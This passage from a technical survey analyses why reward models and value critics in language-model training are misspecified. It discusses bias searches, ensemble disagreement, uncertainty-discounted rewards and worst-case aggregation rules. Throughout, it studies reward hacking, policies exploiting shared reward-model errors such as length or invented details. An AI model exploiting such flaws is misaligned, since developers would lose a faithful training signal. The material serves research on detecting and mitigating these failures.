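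The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates, in 7 of its 20 topics. On unseen prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. One was triple spaces between words, which the search found through a sampled response containing a typing error. Another was an invented quotation from a named official in answers about events that never happened. When Wang and colleagues then added false details to such answers, the reward rose by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 16% of the time.

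Some biases appeared only in particular settings. Putting an answer in list form barely changed the reward across a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but raised it substantially on requests for how-to guides (+2.30), so a developer who checked only the overall average would have missed this bias.

To estimate how much the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted known biases and counted how often the proposal step suggested the right feature. It could find the feature even when the planted signal was weak compared with the noise. It did best when responses with and without the feature were both fairly common in the sample, and did poorly when the feature was rare. Rare features matter most under heavy optimisation, as the hack in Gans's example shows. The tests used only 10 trials per condition, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%.

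Plausible explanations of a reward model's behaviour often turn out to be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested each proposed explanation by editing the responses. Adding the feature it named to the lower-scored response should raise that response's reward, and removing the feature from the higher-scored response should lower its reward. GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Language models that He and colleagues trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but most explanations obtained by simply asking a language model why one response scored higher will probably fail these checks.

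*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model itself, instead of a list of features, to guide the search for its failures.

Repairs offer a further clue about where a bias comes from. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) that represents length. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$ before the final layer computed the reward. If the final layer is linear, with weights $\theta$, this amounts to changing the weights:

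$$\theta^\top\big(h - (p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(\theta - (p^\top\theta)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise edits only the final layer and reports average gains of 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks.

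If new final weights remove a bias, the model class already contained a better reward model, so limited capacity did not cause the bias. The labels, the choice of training examples or a shortage of data must have caused the fitting procedure to produce a worse one. Fein and colleagues could not fix excessive agreement with the user this way, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other harm. That fault may lie deeper in the network's representation.

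### Why data can refute a model class but never confirm it

Control engineers face the same question when they choose a bound on unmodelled dynamics, and their name for the test is model invalidation. The engineer has a model $G$, a bound $w$ on its relative error and a bound $\nu$ on the measurement noise. After driving the plant with a sine wave $u$ and recording the output $y$, the engineer asks whether any plant in the set could have produced that record. At a single frequency, one could if and only if

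$$|y - Gu| \;\le\; |w\,G\,u| + \nu.$$

If the inequality fails, no permitted $\Delta$ fits the data, and the engineer must reject the model, the error bound or the noise bound. If it holds, at least one plant in the set fits the data, but so do countless plants outside the set that behave the same way at this frequency and differently at others.

Whether a test reveals structural error depends on the frequency tested. An engineer might model the plant in the Rohrs experiment as $2/(s+1)$, with an allowed error of 20%. At 1 radian per second the real plant differs from this model by 13%, so with negligible noise the model passes, and repeating the test at that frequency would not change the result. At 8 radians per second the difference is 85%, and one good measurement shows that the plant is outside the allowed error.

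Refutation can fail because a large enough noise bound can account for any discrepancy. Reward modelling has the same problem, since developers can blame surprising labels on careless judges. Checkable answers and repeated labels prevent this by letting developers measure the noise.

Like a passed test, a search that finds no biases does not show that none exist. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. In the safety questions, it rediscovered, without prompting, a strong association with apologetic refusals. In the questions on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features survived validation. Those data may contain no such pattern, or they may contain one that the search's features could not express.

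Random testing gives a statistical guarantee only for the distribution it samples. If 1,000 responses drawn from the reference policy contain no serious scoring error, a developer can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 0.3% of that policy's responses. Suppose one response in 100,000 is overrated by 1 and all the others have equal scores. The test will miss it 99% of the time. The optimised policy gives that response 18% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1, and almost every time with a strength of 0.05.

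## Do value models fail in the same way?

A value model inherits any error in the reward that developers train it on, and it adds an approximation error of its own. If $V_r$ is the policy's true value under a reward $r$, then

$$V_{r^*} - \hat V \;=\; \underbrace{(V_{r^*} - V_{\hat r})}_{\text{inherited from the reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{(V_{\hat r} - \hat V)}_{\text{the value model's own}}.$$

The second term splits into structural error and parameter error, just as a reward model's error does.

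Even a perfect critic inherits the error in the reward it is trained on. If the learned reward is too high by $e$ at every step, the value is too high by $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100e$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the task never ends, this changes no decisions, because every state gains the same amount. The error can change decisions when it applies only to some behaviour. At the same $\gamma$, a behaviour that the reward model overrates by 0.01 per step looks a full point better than it is, enough to outweigh an immediate one-off reward of 0.9. If the task can end, even a constant positive error rewards the policy for prolonging the task. In much language-model training, the reward comes once, at the end, and $\gamma = 1$, so the value model inherits the reward error at its original size.

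### Learning from its own predictions

The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, $s'$. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The right-hand side also defines an operation on any function $v$, the Bellman operator $(Tv)(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma v(s')]$. The true value function is the only function that $T$ leaves unchanged, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting function (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022, *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*). At $\gamma = 0.99$, each application is guaranteed to reduce the largest error by only 1%, so halving that error can take 69 applications.

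Temporal-difference (TD) learning approximates this process from samples. After each observed step, it moves $\hat V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. This target includes the model's own prediction, so an error at one state enters the training targets for the states that lead to it. This doesn't happen when a reward model is fitted to recorded labels, because the labels don't depend on the model's predictions.

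Because of the loop, theorists distinguish two properties of a model class. Realisability means that the class contains the true value function. Completeness means that applying $T$ to any member of the class gives another member. A class can be realisable without being complete. Suppose state A gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Both states have value 1, so the class of constant functions is realisable. But applying $T$ to the constant 0 gives 0.1 at A and 1 at B, which is not constant, so the class is not complete. The smaller class whose only member is the constant 1 is complete. Enlarging a class can therefore make it lose completeness, though never realisability, so a bigger network is a less certain remedy for a value model than for a reward model.

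Without realisability, TD learning may not even reach the best-in-class model. The gap is easiest to calculate for a linear class, whose members are weighted sums of fixed features. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square size of a function over the training data, and let $\Pi$ replace a function with the closest member of the class. With unlimited data, TD learning settles on a $\hat v$ that satisfies $\hat v = \Pi T\hat v$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

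$$\|V-\hat v\|^2 = \|V - \Pi V\|^2 + \|\Pi V - \hat v\|^2.$$

Since $V = TV$, the last term is the squared size of $\Pi TV - \Pi T\hat v$. If the data come from the policy's own long-run behaviour, $T$ shrinks the difference between two functions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and $\Pi$ never enlarges it. The last term is therefore at most $\gamma^2\|V-\hat v\|^2$, which gives

$$\|V-\hat v\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|V-\Pi V\|.$$

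At $\gamma = 0.99$, the structural error grows by a factor of at most about 7, compared with a factor of 1 in ordinary regression. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) credit this bound to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*. The argument resembles the small-gain theorem in control, because an error shrinks each time it passes from prediction to target and back.

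### Data from another policy

The error can grow as it passes through the targets when the data does not come from a long run of the policy itself. The root-mean-square error weights each state by how often it appears in the data as a starting point. Over a long run of the policy, transitions enter each state as often as they leave it. Data from another source may contain many transitions into a state that seldom appears as a starting point. A large error at that state hardly affects the average but enters many targets.

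Amortila and colleagues give an example with two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, which gives no reward and never ends, so the true values are 1 and 0. Both states have the same single feature, so the critic must give them the same value. If half the data come from each state, the best shared value is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, TD learning instead solves $v = 0.5 + 0.99v$ and gets 50. Its error is 99 times the smallest possible. If 99% of the data came from the first state, its error would be 985 times the smallest possible. If the data came from running the policy for a long time, almost all of them would come from the second state, and the TD estimate would be close to 0.

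A better algorithm can't solve this. Suppose that in a second environment both states give a reward of 1 at random half the time, forever. Both are worth 50, and the class contains the true value function. A learner given only the shared feature gets identical data from the two environments. Answering 50 is the only way to avoid an unnecessary error in the second environment, but that answer is badly wrong in the first.

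Amortila and colleagues also work out the smallest factor that any method can guarantee with unlimited data. For a standard least-squares version of TD learning, the factor is at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \Big(\frac{\gamma\,\kappa}{\sigma}\Big)^2}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much one step of the policy can magnify an error after $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the class. The number $\sigma$ is close to zero when the equations that TD learning solves barely determine an answer. In the two-state example with equal data, $\kappa = \sqrt2$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, so the bound is 140, while the actual factor is 99. When $\kappa/\sigma$ is large, there are problems on which no method improves on this bound by more than a constant factor.

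In some cases every method's factor is infinite. In the simplest one, the data come only from a state that always leads to a second state, and they don't include the second state's reward. The class can represent the first state's value exactly, but the data don't determine it. But if the data cover every state and the learner can tell the states apart, the best factor is 1, because the learner can estimate all the rewards and transitions and calculate the values from them.

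### Features that are almost good enough

Structural error can also raise the amount of data an agent needs. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider an agent that goes left or right at each of $H$ levels of a tree. One final state has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. They describe each state by a random vector of $d$ numbers. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so for any chosen state, some linear function of the vectors is close to 1 at that state and within a small $\delta$ of 0 at the others. Every policy's value function is therefore within $\delta$ of a linear one, but the vectors don't reveal which final state has the reward.

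Du and colleagues prove that the number of attempts the agent needs grows at least in proportion to the smaller of $2^H$ and $e^{d\delta^2/16}$. With 32,000 features, an error of 0.1 and 30 levels, the smaller is the second, about 485 million. The bound holds even if the agent knows the whole tree in advance but not the reward. If the features could represent the best policy's values exactly, a manageable number of attempts would be enough in a deterministic task like this one.

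Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that an agent can find a good action with few tests if it accepts a larger loss of reward. They first consider a problem with a single decision, where a linear function of $d$ features predicts every action's reward to within $\varepsilon$. The agent tests about $4d\log\log d + 16$ carefully chosen actions and fits a line to the results. The action that looks best then has a reward within about $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the highest available. With 100 features, that means 627 tests and a loss of up to about $30\varepsilon$, even if there are billions of actions. Requiring a loss close to $\varepsilon$ can make the number of tests exponential in $d$.

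The factor of $\sqrt d$ does not appear in supervised learning, because the average prediction error on new data from the same distribution stays close to $\varepsilon$. The factor arises from choosing the action with the highest predicted value, which can lead to the case where the prediction is worst.

For tasks with many steps and a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues give a bound on the loss that is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$. They believe the dependence on $\gamma$ cannot be improved.

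| $\gamma$ | Constant reward error passed to value, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | TD learning on the policy's own data, $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ | Choosing actions with a simulator, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ (times $\sqrt d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22 | 1,000,000 |

With 100 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last bound is about $100{,}000\,\varepsilon$, ignoring a constant factor. Values in that setting never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001. These are all worst-case results. Features learned for a real task probably carry more information about where the reward is than random vectors do, and critics often work well in practice. But a small structural error in the value function does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

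### Why critics can agree on a wrong value

Suppose a developer trains ten critics on the two states that share a feature, this time by fitting the total reward that followed each visit. With equal data from the two states, all ten converge on 0.5. Different random seeds don't change this, because each critic has one adjustable number with one best setting. The critics' disagreement is zero, but each is wrong by 0.5 in both states. As with reward models, disagreement reflects only the errors that members do not share.

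Ten TD critics would agree just as closely on 50. But the developer can observe the total learned reward that follows a state, which provides a check that reward models lack. No observed total exceeds 1, so 50 must be wrong. The estimate of 0.5 is harder to refute because it exactly matches the average total, and only someone who could tell the two states apart would see the error.

Filos and colleagues build an ensemble from different kinds of estimate. Their agent learns a value function $\hat v$ and a model of the environment. They apply the model's version of $T$ to $\hat v$ zero, one, two or more times to get a series of estimates for the same state. If the model distinguishes the two states, a critic stuck at 0.5 gives the first state estimates of 0.5, then about 1.5, then values that approach 1, and this spread reveals the error. They found the signal useful for exploration and for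 acting safely in unfamiliar conditions.

The estimates should agree if both classes contain the truth and learning finds it, but agreement does not prove they are right. If the environment model also uses only the shared feature, it predicts an average reward of 0.5 per step. Combining that reward with a TD critic's value estimate of 50 gives $0.5 + 0.99\times 50 = 50$ every time.

### Shared targets and shared layers

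Two common design choices make critics more alike than necessary. One is to train every critic towards the same target. An example is a long chain of states, each worth the discounted value of the next, where each round of fitting gives every critic a new, independent error with standard deviation 1. If each critic learns from its own predictions and $\gamma = 0.99$, errors build up to a standard deviation of 7.1, and the critics disagree by the same amount. If five critics all learn from their average prediction, each critic's error has a standard deviation of 3.3, but they disagree by only 1. Averaging makes the critics more accurate, but their disagreement understates the error by a factor of more than three.

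Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that a penalty for uncertainty can become a bonus in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Many algorithms guard against overrated actions by training all critics towards the same target, the average prediction minus the standard deviation. For very wide networks, they show that the resulting penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, and some weights can be negative. For example, two standard deviations of 1 with weights of 1 and −2 give a penalty of −1, which is a bonus. If each critic has its own target, the penalty is the standard deviation of the weighted sum and can't be negative. In 221 of 1,000 simulations of a small linear problem, shared targets produced a bonus.

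Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that completely separate critic networks did much better on hard maze tasks than ensembles that share parameters and need less compute.

The other design choice is to have the members share layers. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of this in the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. It is a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state rather than its future reward. A follow-up version has five members and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, so that a policy trained in the simulator avoids states the model predicts badly. In the released version, each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. All five also receive the same input at each simulated step, the average of their previous predictions.

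Disagreement between ensemble members had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over simulations of up to 100 steps, but the disagreement was far too small. Over 100 steps, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised this to 33%. Scaling up the penalty by a constant does not fix the problem, because the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger over 100.

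Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on held-out recordings. When each member continued from its own predictions, ensembles with shared layers reached 42%, and ensembles of three separately trained models reached 48%. Part of that gain may have come from the separate models having more parameters and seeing the data in a different order. Even after a single step, before errors could accumulate, the squared error of five separate models was 2.6 times what their spread implied. The excess could be structural error, or parameter error from their shared training data.

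Singh used data from one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the experiment does not show how much the undersized penalty would harm a policy's performance. Critics that share layers have the same weakness in principle, because their estimates can differ only in how they use the output of those layers, but these measurements do not show how large the weakness is for critics.

### Discounting rewards by measured uncertainty

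Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the link between disagreement and misspecification an explicit assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat r(s,a) - r^*(s,a)\big| \;\le\; f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h).$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among an ensemble of critics, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators, and $f$ increases with both. The agent then chooses the action with the highest discounted value. With Singha's settings, that value is

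$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h},$$

where $\mu$ is the critics' average. An action with an average value of 10 and spreads that add up to 1 scores 5, and loses to an action that everyone values at 6.

The assumption is reasonable when the reward is wrong because data are scarce and the critics' estimates differ as a result, or when annotators disagree about the cases the reward gets wrong. It fails when all the critics and annotators make the same mistake. If they all value a hack at 10, both spreads are zero and the hack keeps its full score. Making $f(0,0)$ large enough to cover shared errors would preserve the inequality, but the formula would still discount nothing at zero spread. Shared targets and layers make this problem worse by shrinking $\sigma_m$. The method can also discount a correct reward because annotators have different tastes. Singha acknowledges that the critics can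 reach "spurious agreement" and that the method preserves systematic biases in human feedback.

Singha tested the method in grid worlds with trap squares that give a deceptive reward. In the largest grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm. In the smallest, trap visits averaged 16.2 without discounting, 4 with discounting for the critics' disagreement alone, 9 for the annotators' disagreement alone, and about 0 for both.

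The annotators were simulated, however, and the appendix shows that one of them was noisier at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere. The other two had constant noise. The typical disagreement among the three therefore rose from about 0.22 to 0.61 at the traps, where the reward was deceptive. Because the simulation built in this higher disagreement, the test shows that discounting works when disagreement marks the traps, but it doesn't show whether real annotators would disagree more there.

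The formula also works badly for negative values. Dividing −4 by 2 gives −2, so the agent prefers the more uncertain of two equally bad actions. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values, but each step in these grids has a reward of −0.1, and the average true return in the smallest grid was −4.0. An agent would get exactly that return by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the trap or the goal. But the average observed return was 9.1, which suggests that the agent reached the goal, where the reward is 10. It is therefore unclear from the published figures how well the agent performed its task.

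## Does taking the worst case over several reward models protect against structural error?

The members of an ensemble often score the same response differently, and a developer has to combine their scores into a single number before training a policy. A cautious developer uses a number below the average when the members disagree. Coste and colleagues found that this reduced overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Structural error is harder to protect against because the members may all share it.

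### Three rules and one formula

Let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the members' scores for a response, with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Developers commonly use one of three rules:

- the mean, $\hat\mu$
- the minimum, $\min_i r_i$
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2$.

Researchers still use the minimum. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several implicit rewards from DPO.

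Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one problem. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/K$. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price for the change:

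$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$. Writing $p$ in terms of $Q^*$ gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the effective reward is

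$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary thus mirrors the optimised policy, multiplying each probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the score instead of growing.

When $\beta$ is large, the formula expands to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided $p$ is. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only the mean remains. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the expansion stops after the second term and gives the variance rule exactly, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

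Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the policy's penalty strength $\tau$, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes. A developer might strongly distrust the scores and still want to let the policy move far from the reference.

Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward does not produce caution by itself. Hahami and colleagues also treat choosing a response as an inference problem, in which a response with reward $r$ counts as "optimal" with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging over the uncertainty then gives $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is above the mean reward whenever the ensemble members disagree. The caution in the other formula therefore comes entirely from the adversary.

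### Eight members approve and two object

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the rules with an ensemble of ten members, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two flag it. If approval means a score of 1 and an objection means −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. The results for several values of $\beta$ are:

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two objectors | Exact formula | Variance rule, $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ |
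|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | −1.00 | No lower limit |

The exact formula never goes below −1, because the adversary can only reweight scores that some member has given. The variance rule goes far below −1, which Hahami and colleagues count as a fault because no distribution over the ten scores can average less than the lowest score.

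At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance rule ranks a response that all ten members score at −1 above the response that eight of them approve, because the first gets −1 and the second gets −2.60. If the eight approving members raised their scores from 1 to 2, the second response's result would fall further, to −5.80.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), a decision theory paper, shows that subtracting a multiple of the variance corresponds to an adversary with a quadratic penalty instead of a KL penalty, but only as long as raising an outcome never lowers the total. Otherwise, the adversary would need negative probabilities. This condition fails in the ten-member case at $\beta = 0.1$, where the adversary would have to give the objectors a weight of 340% and the other members −240%. If weights can't be negative, the same adversary can lower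 the value only to −0.80.

Yet Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few members provide too little data to estimate the finer features of $p$. Even the variance is uncertain by about 71% with five members. The recommendation makes more sense if the members are a sample from a wider distribution, since values below every sampled score are then possible. But the rule then depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. If $p$ is normal with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64, the adversary at $\beta = 0.1$ moves the mean down eight standard deviations to −5.8, and ten scores contain no information about how likely such a low reward is.

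### Why the penalty disappears when members agree

To protect against an error that doesn't show up in any member's score, a rule would have to give the response a lower score than every member does. The variance rule can do this, but only where the members' scores differ. If all ten members give a score of 1 to a response whose true quality is −3, the mean and minimum are both 1, the variance is 0, and the exact formula gives 1 for every $\beta$.

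The same holds whenever the members share part of their error. If every member's score for a response rises by $c$, then the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula all rise by $c$. So none of these rules reduces a shared error, which Afrin and Shihab showed cannot be detected from the scores.

Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help much. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to short answers, refitted lines predicted a reward of 3.17 at $l=3$ with a spread of 0.04, while the true reward was −3. At $\beta=0.1$, the variance rule subtracts only about 0.01 from the prediction. To cover the whole error, $\lambda$ would have to be about 3,200. With a hundred times as much data, it would have to be about 320,000, because the extra data would shrink only the variance.

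Conservative rules can even favour an answer that exploits an error all the ensemble members share. Suppose five members score a good answer at 1.5 and five at 0.5, while all ten score a hack at 0.8. The mean selects the good answer, 1.0 against 0.8, but the minimum selects the hack, 0.8 against 0.5. The exact formula at $\beta=0.1$ and the variance rule for any $\lambda$ above 0.8 also select the hack. These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing can happen wherever members disagree more about good answers than about answers with a flaw they all miss.

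### Distrusting the weights and distrusting the models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent draw a distinction in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that explains why the ensemble rules are limited in this way. A person who has several models and a prior over them may doubt the prior or may doubt the models themselves.

For a person who doubts only the prior, they derive the same expression that Hahami and colleagues propose for ensembles, with each model's expected utility in place of a member's score. They note that other researchers had used this expression to represent concern about misspecification, but they read it as concern about the weights on known models, each of which the person trusts. Applied to an ensemble, the KL adversary varies the weight of one tenth on each member, but doesn't account for the possibility that no member predicts the true reward.

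A person who doubts the models needs an adversary that can change each model's predictions. In Hansen and Sargent's example, a single model predicts a normally distributed outcome with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the adversary lowers the value to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This resembles the variance rule, but $\sigma^2$ here measures the spread of outcomes that one model predicts rather than the disagreement between models, so the deduction remains when there is only one model or when ten models agree.

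Hansen and Sargent argue against a Bayesian alternative, adding models to the prior until it covers the possible errors, because there are too many nearby models for this to work. Even the flexible priors of nonparametric statistics assign probability zero to a large part of the space of possible distributions.

### Structured and unstructured models

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turn this idea into a general decision rule that distinguishes structured from unstructured models. Structured models are those a decision maker has substantive reasons to consider, such as the climate models available to a government. Unstructured models are all other probability distributions. No theory supports them, and they are used only to assess how much harm an error in the structured models could do.

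Let $f$ be an action, $u(f)$ the utility of its result, and $\mathcal Q$ the set of structured models. The decision maker values $f$ at

$$V(f) = \min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \min_{q\in \mathcal Q} c(p,q)\Big\}.$$

The outer minimum runs over all distributions $p$, structured or not. The cost $c(p,q)$ is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so distributions far from every structured model have less influence. If the cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the expression simplifies to

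$$V(f) = \min_{q\in \mathcal Q}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

The decision maker applies the entropic formula inside each structured model, then takes the lowest result.

As $\beta$ grows without limit, the penalty on unstructured models becomes so large that they no longer affect the decision. This leaves the worst case over the structured models, $\min_{q\in \mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_q[u(f)]$, which economists call max-min. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that max-min is neutral towards misspecification, meaning that if $f$ has at least as much expected utility as $g$ under every structured model, the decision maker finds $f$ at least as good as $g$. Max-min has this property because an action that does at least as well under every model also does at least as well under its worst one. They also prove that, among the preferences that satisfy their axioms,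 only max-min has it. Taking the minimum over an ensemble is therefore cautious about which member is right, but fully trusts that one of them is.

### An example where the two criteria disagree

Suppose a developer must either release an optimised policy or keep the reference policy. Releasing is worth 10 if the reward model's scores are still accurate on the new outputs, and −20 if they aren't. Keeping the reference policy is worth 8 for certain. The developer has two structured models, which give failure probabilities of 1% and 2%.

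Under these models, releasing has an expected utility of 9.7 or 9.4. The plain worst case is 9.4, which is more than 8, so a developer who uses max-min releases the policy. With a KL cost and $\beta = 10$, the value of releasing is instead

$$-10\log\big(0.98\,e^{-1} + 0.02\,e^{2}\big) = 6.77,$$

and the developer keeps the reference policy. The adversary starts from the 2% model and raises the chance of failure to 29%. Both structured models favour releasing, so this developer overrules a unanimous verdict, which someone neutral towards misspecification would never do.

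The decision switches at a $\beta$ of about 13.8. For a developer who prefers to use ordinary probabilities, the two options are equal when the chance of failure is 6.7%. If the developer believes the true chance is higher, it makes sense to keep the reference policy.

The protection does not cover outcomes that every structured model rules out, which matters for reward models. This is because the KL divergence is infinite if $p$ allows an outcome to which $q$ gives probability zero. If both structured models had ruled out failure, releasing would be worth 10 for every $\beta$. The limitation follows from one of the theory's axioms, which requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two actions if every structured model is certain that they have the same result. Without that axiom, the theory allows other measures of distance, which need not have this limitation.

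An ordinary reward model outputs one number with no spread, so it gives such an adversary nothing to change. Adding the same spread to every response isn't enough. In the straight-line example, the scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\beta = 1/30$, treating that noise as the spread lowers every prediction by 3.75, so the differences between answers stay the same and the policy still drifts towards long ones. To stop this drift, the spread would have to be wider for answers longer than those in the training data, and the developer would have to decide how much wider without any data on such answers.

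### Is it rational to plan for the worst case?

Many Bayesians reject worst-case rules altogether. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, a critique of the use of such rules in monetary policy, Sims objects that they violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one action to another however an uncertain event turned out, you should prefer it before you know the outcome.

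A closely related violation appears in a famous thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Consider two choices between bets that pay 1:

| Choice | Bet | Worst-case chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | 0 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Max-min picks red in the first choice, and black or yellow in the second. But within each choice, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so only the payoffs on red and black should matter, and those are the same in both choices. No single probability distribution justifies both decisions. Sims warns that someone who decides this way can be led into a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

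This objection applies to the minimum over several models, but not to the KL adversary against a single distribution. The value $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^{-u/\beta}]$ ranks actions the same way as expected utility with the utility function $-e^{-u/\beta}$, which is more averse to risk than $u$. Someone who has one structured model and fears that it is wrong can therefore satisfy the sure-thing principle. Hahami and colleagues' formula satisfies it for the same reason.

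Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, reviews the wider dispute over worst-case rules, in which the economist Lars Svensson argues that very unlikely models can determine the decision. Barlevy answers that people use these rules precisely because they can't assign the probabilities that would show a model to be unlikely. A further answer for reward models is that optimisation makes overrated responses more common. Svensson's objection still has force against taking the minimum of an ensemble, because a low score from one badly trained member can rule out a response that all the others rate correctly.

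The statistician Leonard Savage found the max-min rule too pessimistic and suggested minimising regret, the shortfall from the best action available in each case. Applied to the two structured models in the release example, his rule also favours releasing, because releasing is the best action under both. It is no more sensitive to misspecification than max-min.

Barlevy concludes that whether to follow the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. Many people make Ellsberg's choices in experiments, and some stand by them. Barlevy also cites a result that expected-utility maximisers are open to certain other kinds of Dutch book.

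Deciding which possibilities to include is a more practical difficulty. Barlevy contrasts economic policy with a puzzle about a hiker who knows a straight road is one mile away but has forgotten in which direction. The possible roads are all the straight lines one mile from the hiker, so "worst case" has a clear meaning, and the best route guarantees reaching the road within about 6.40 miles. In economics, someone has to choose a central model and decide how much the alternatives may differ from it. One suggestion is to include only models that are hard to reject using past data. This works badly for reward models, because their training data cannot rule out errors on unfamiliar responses.

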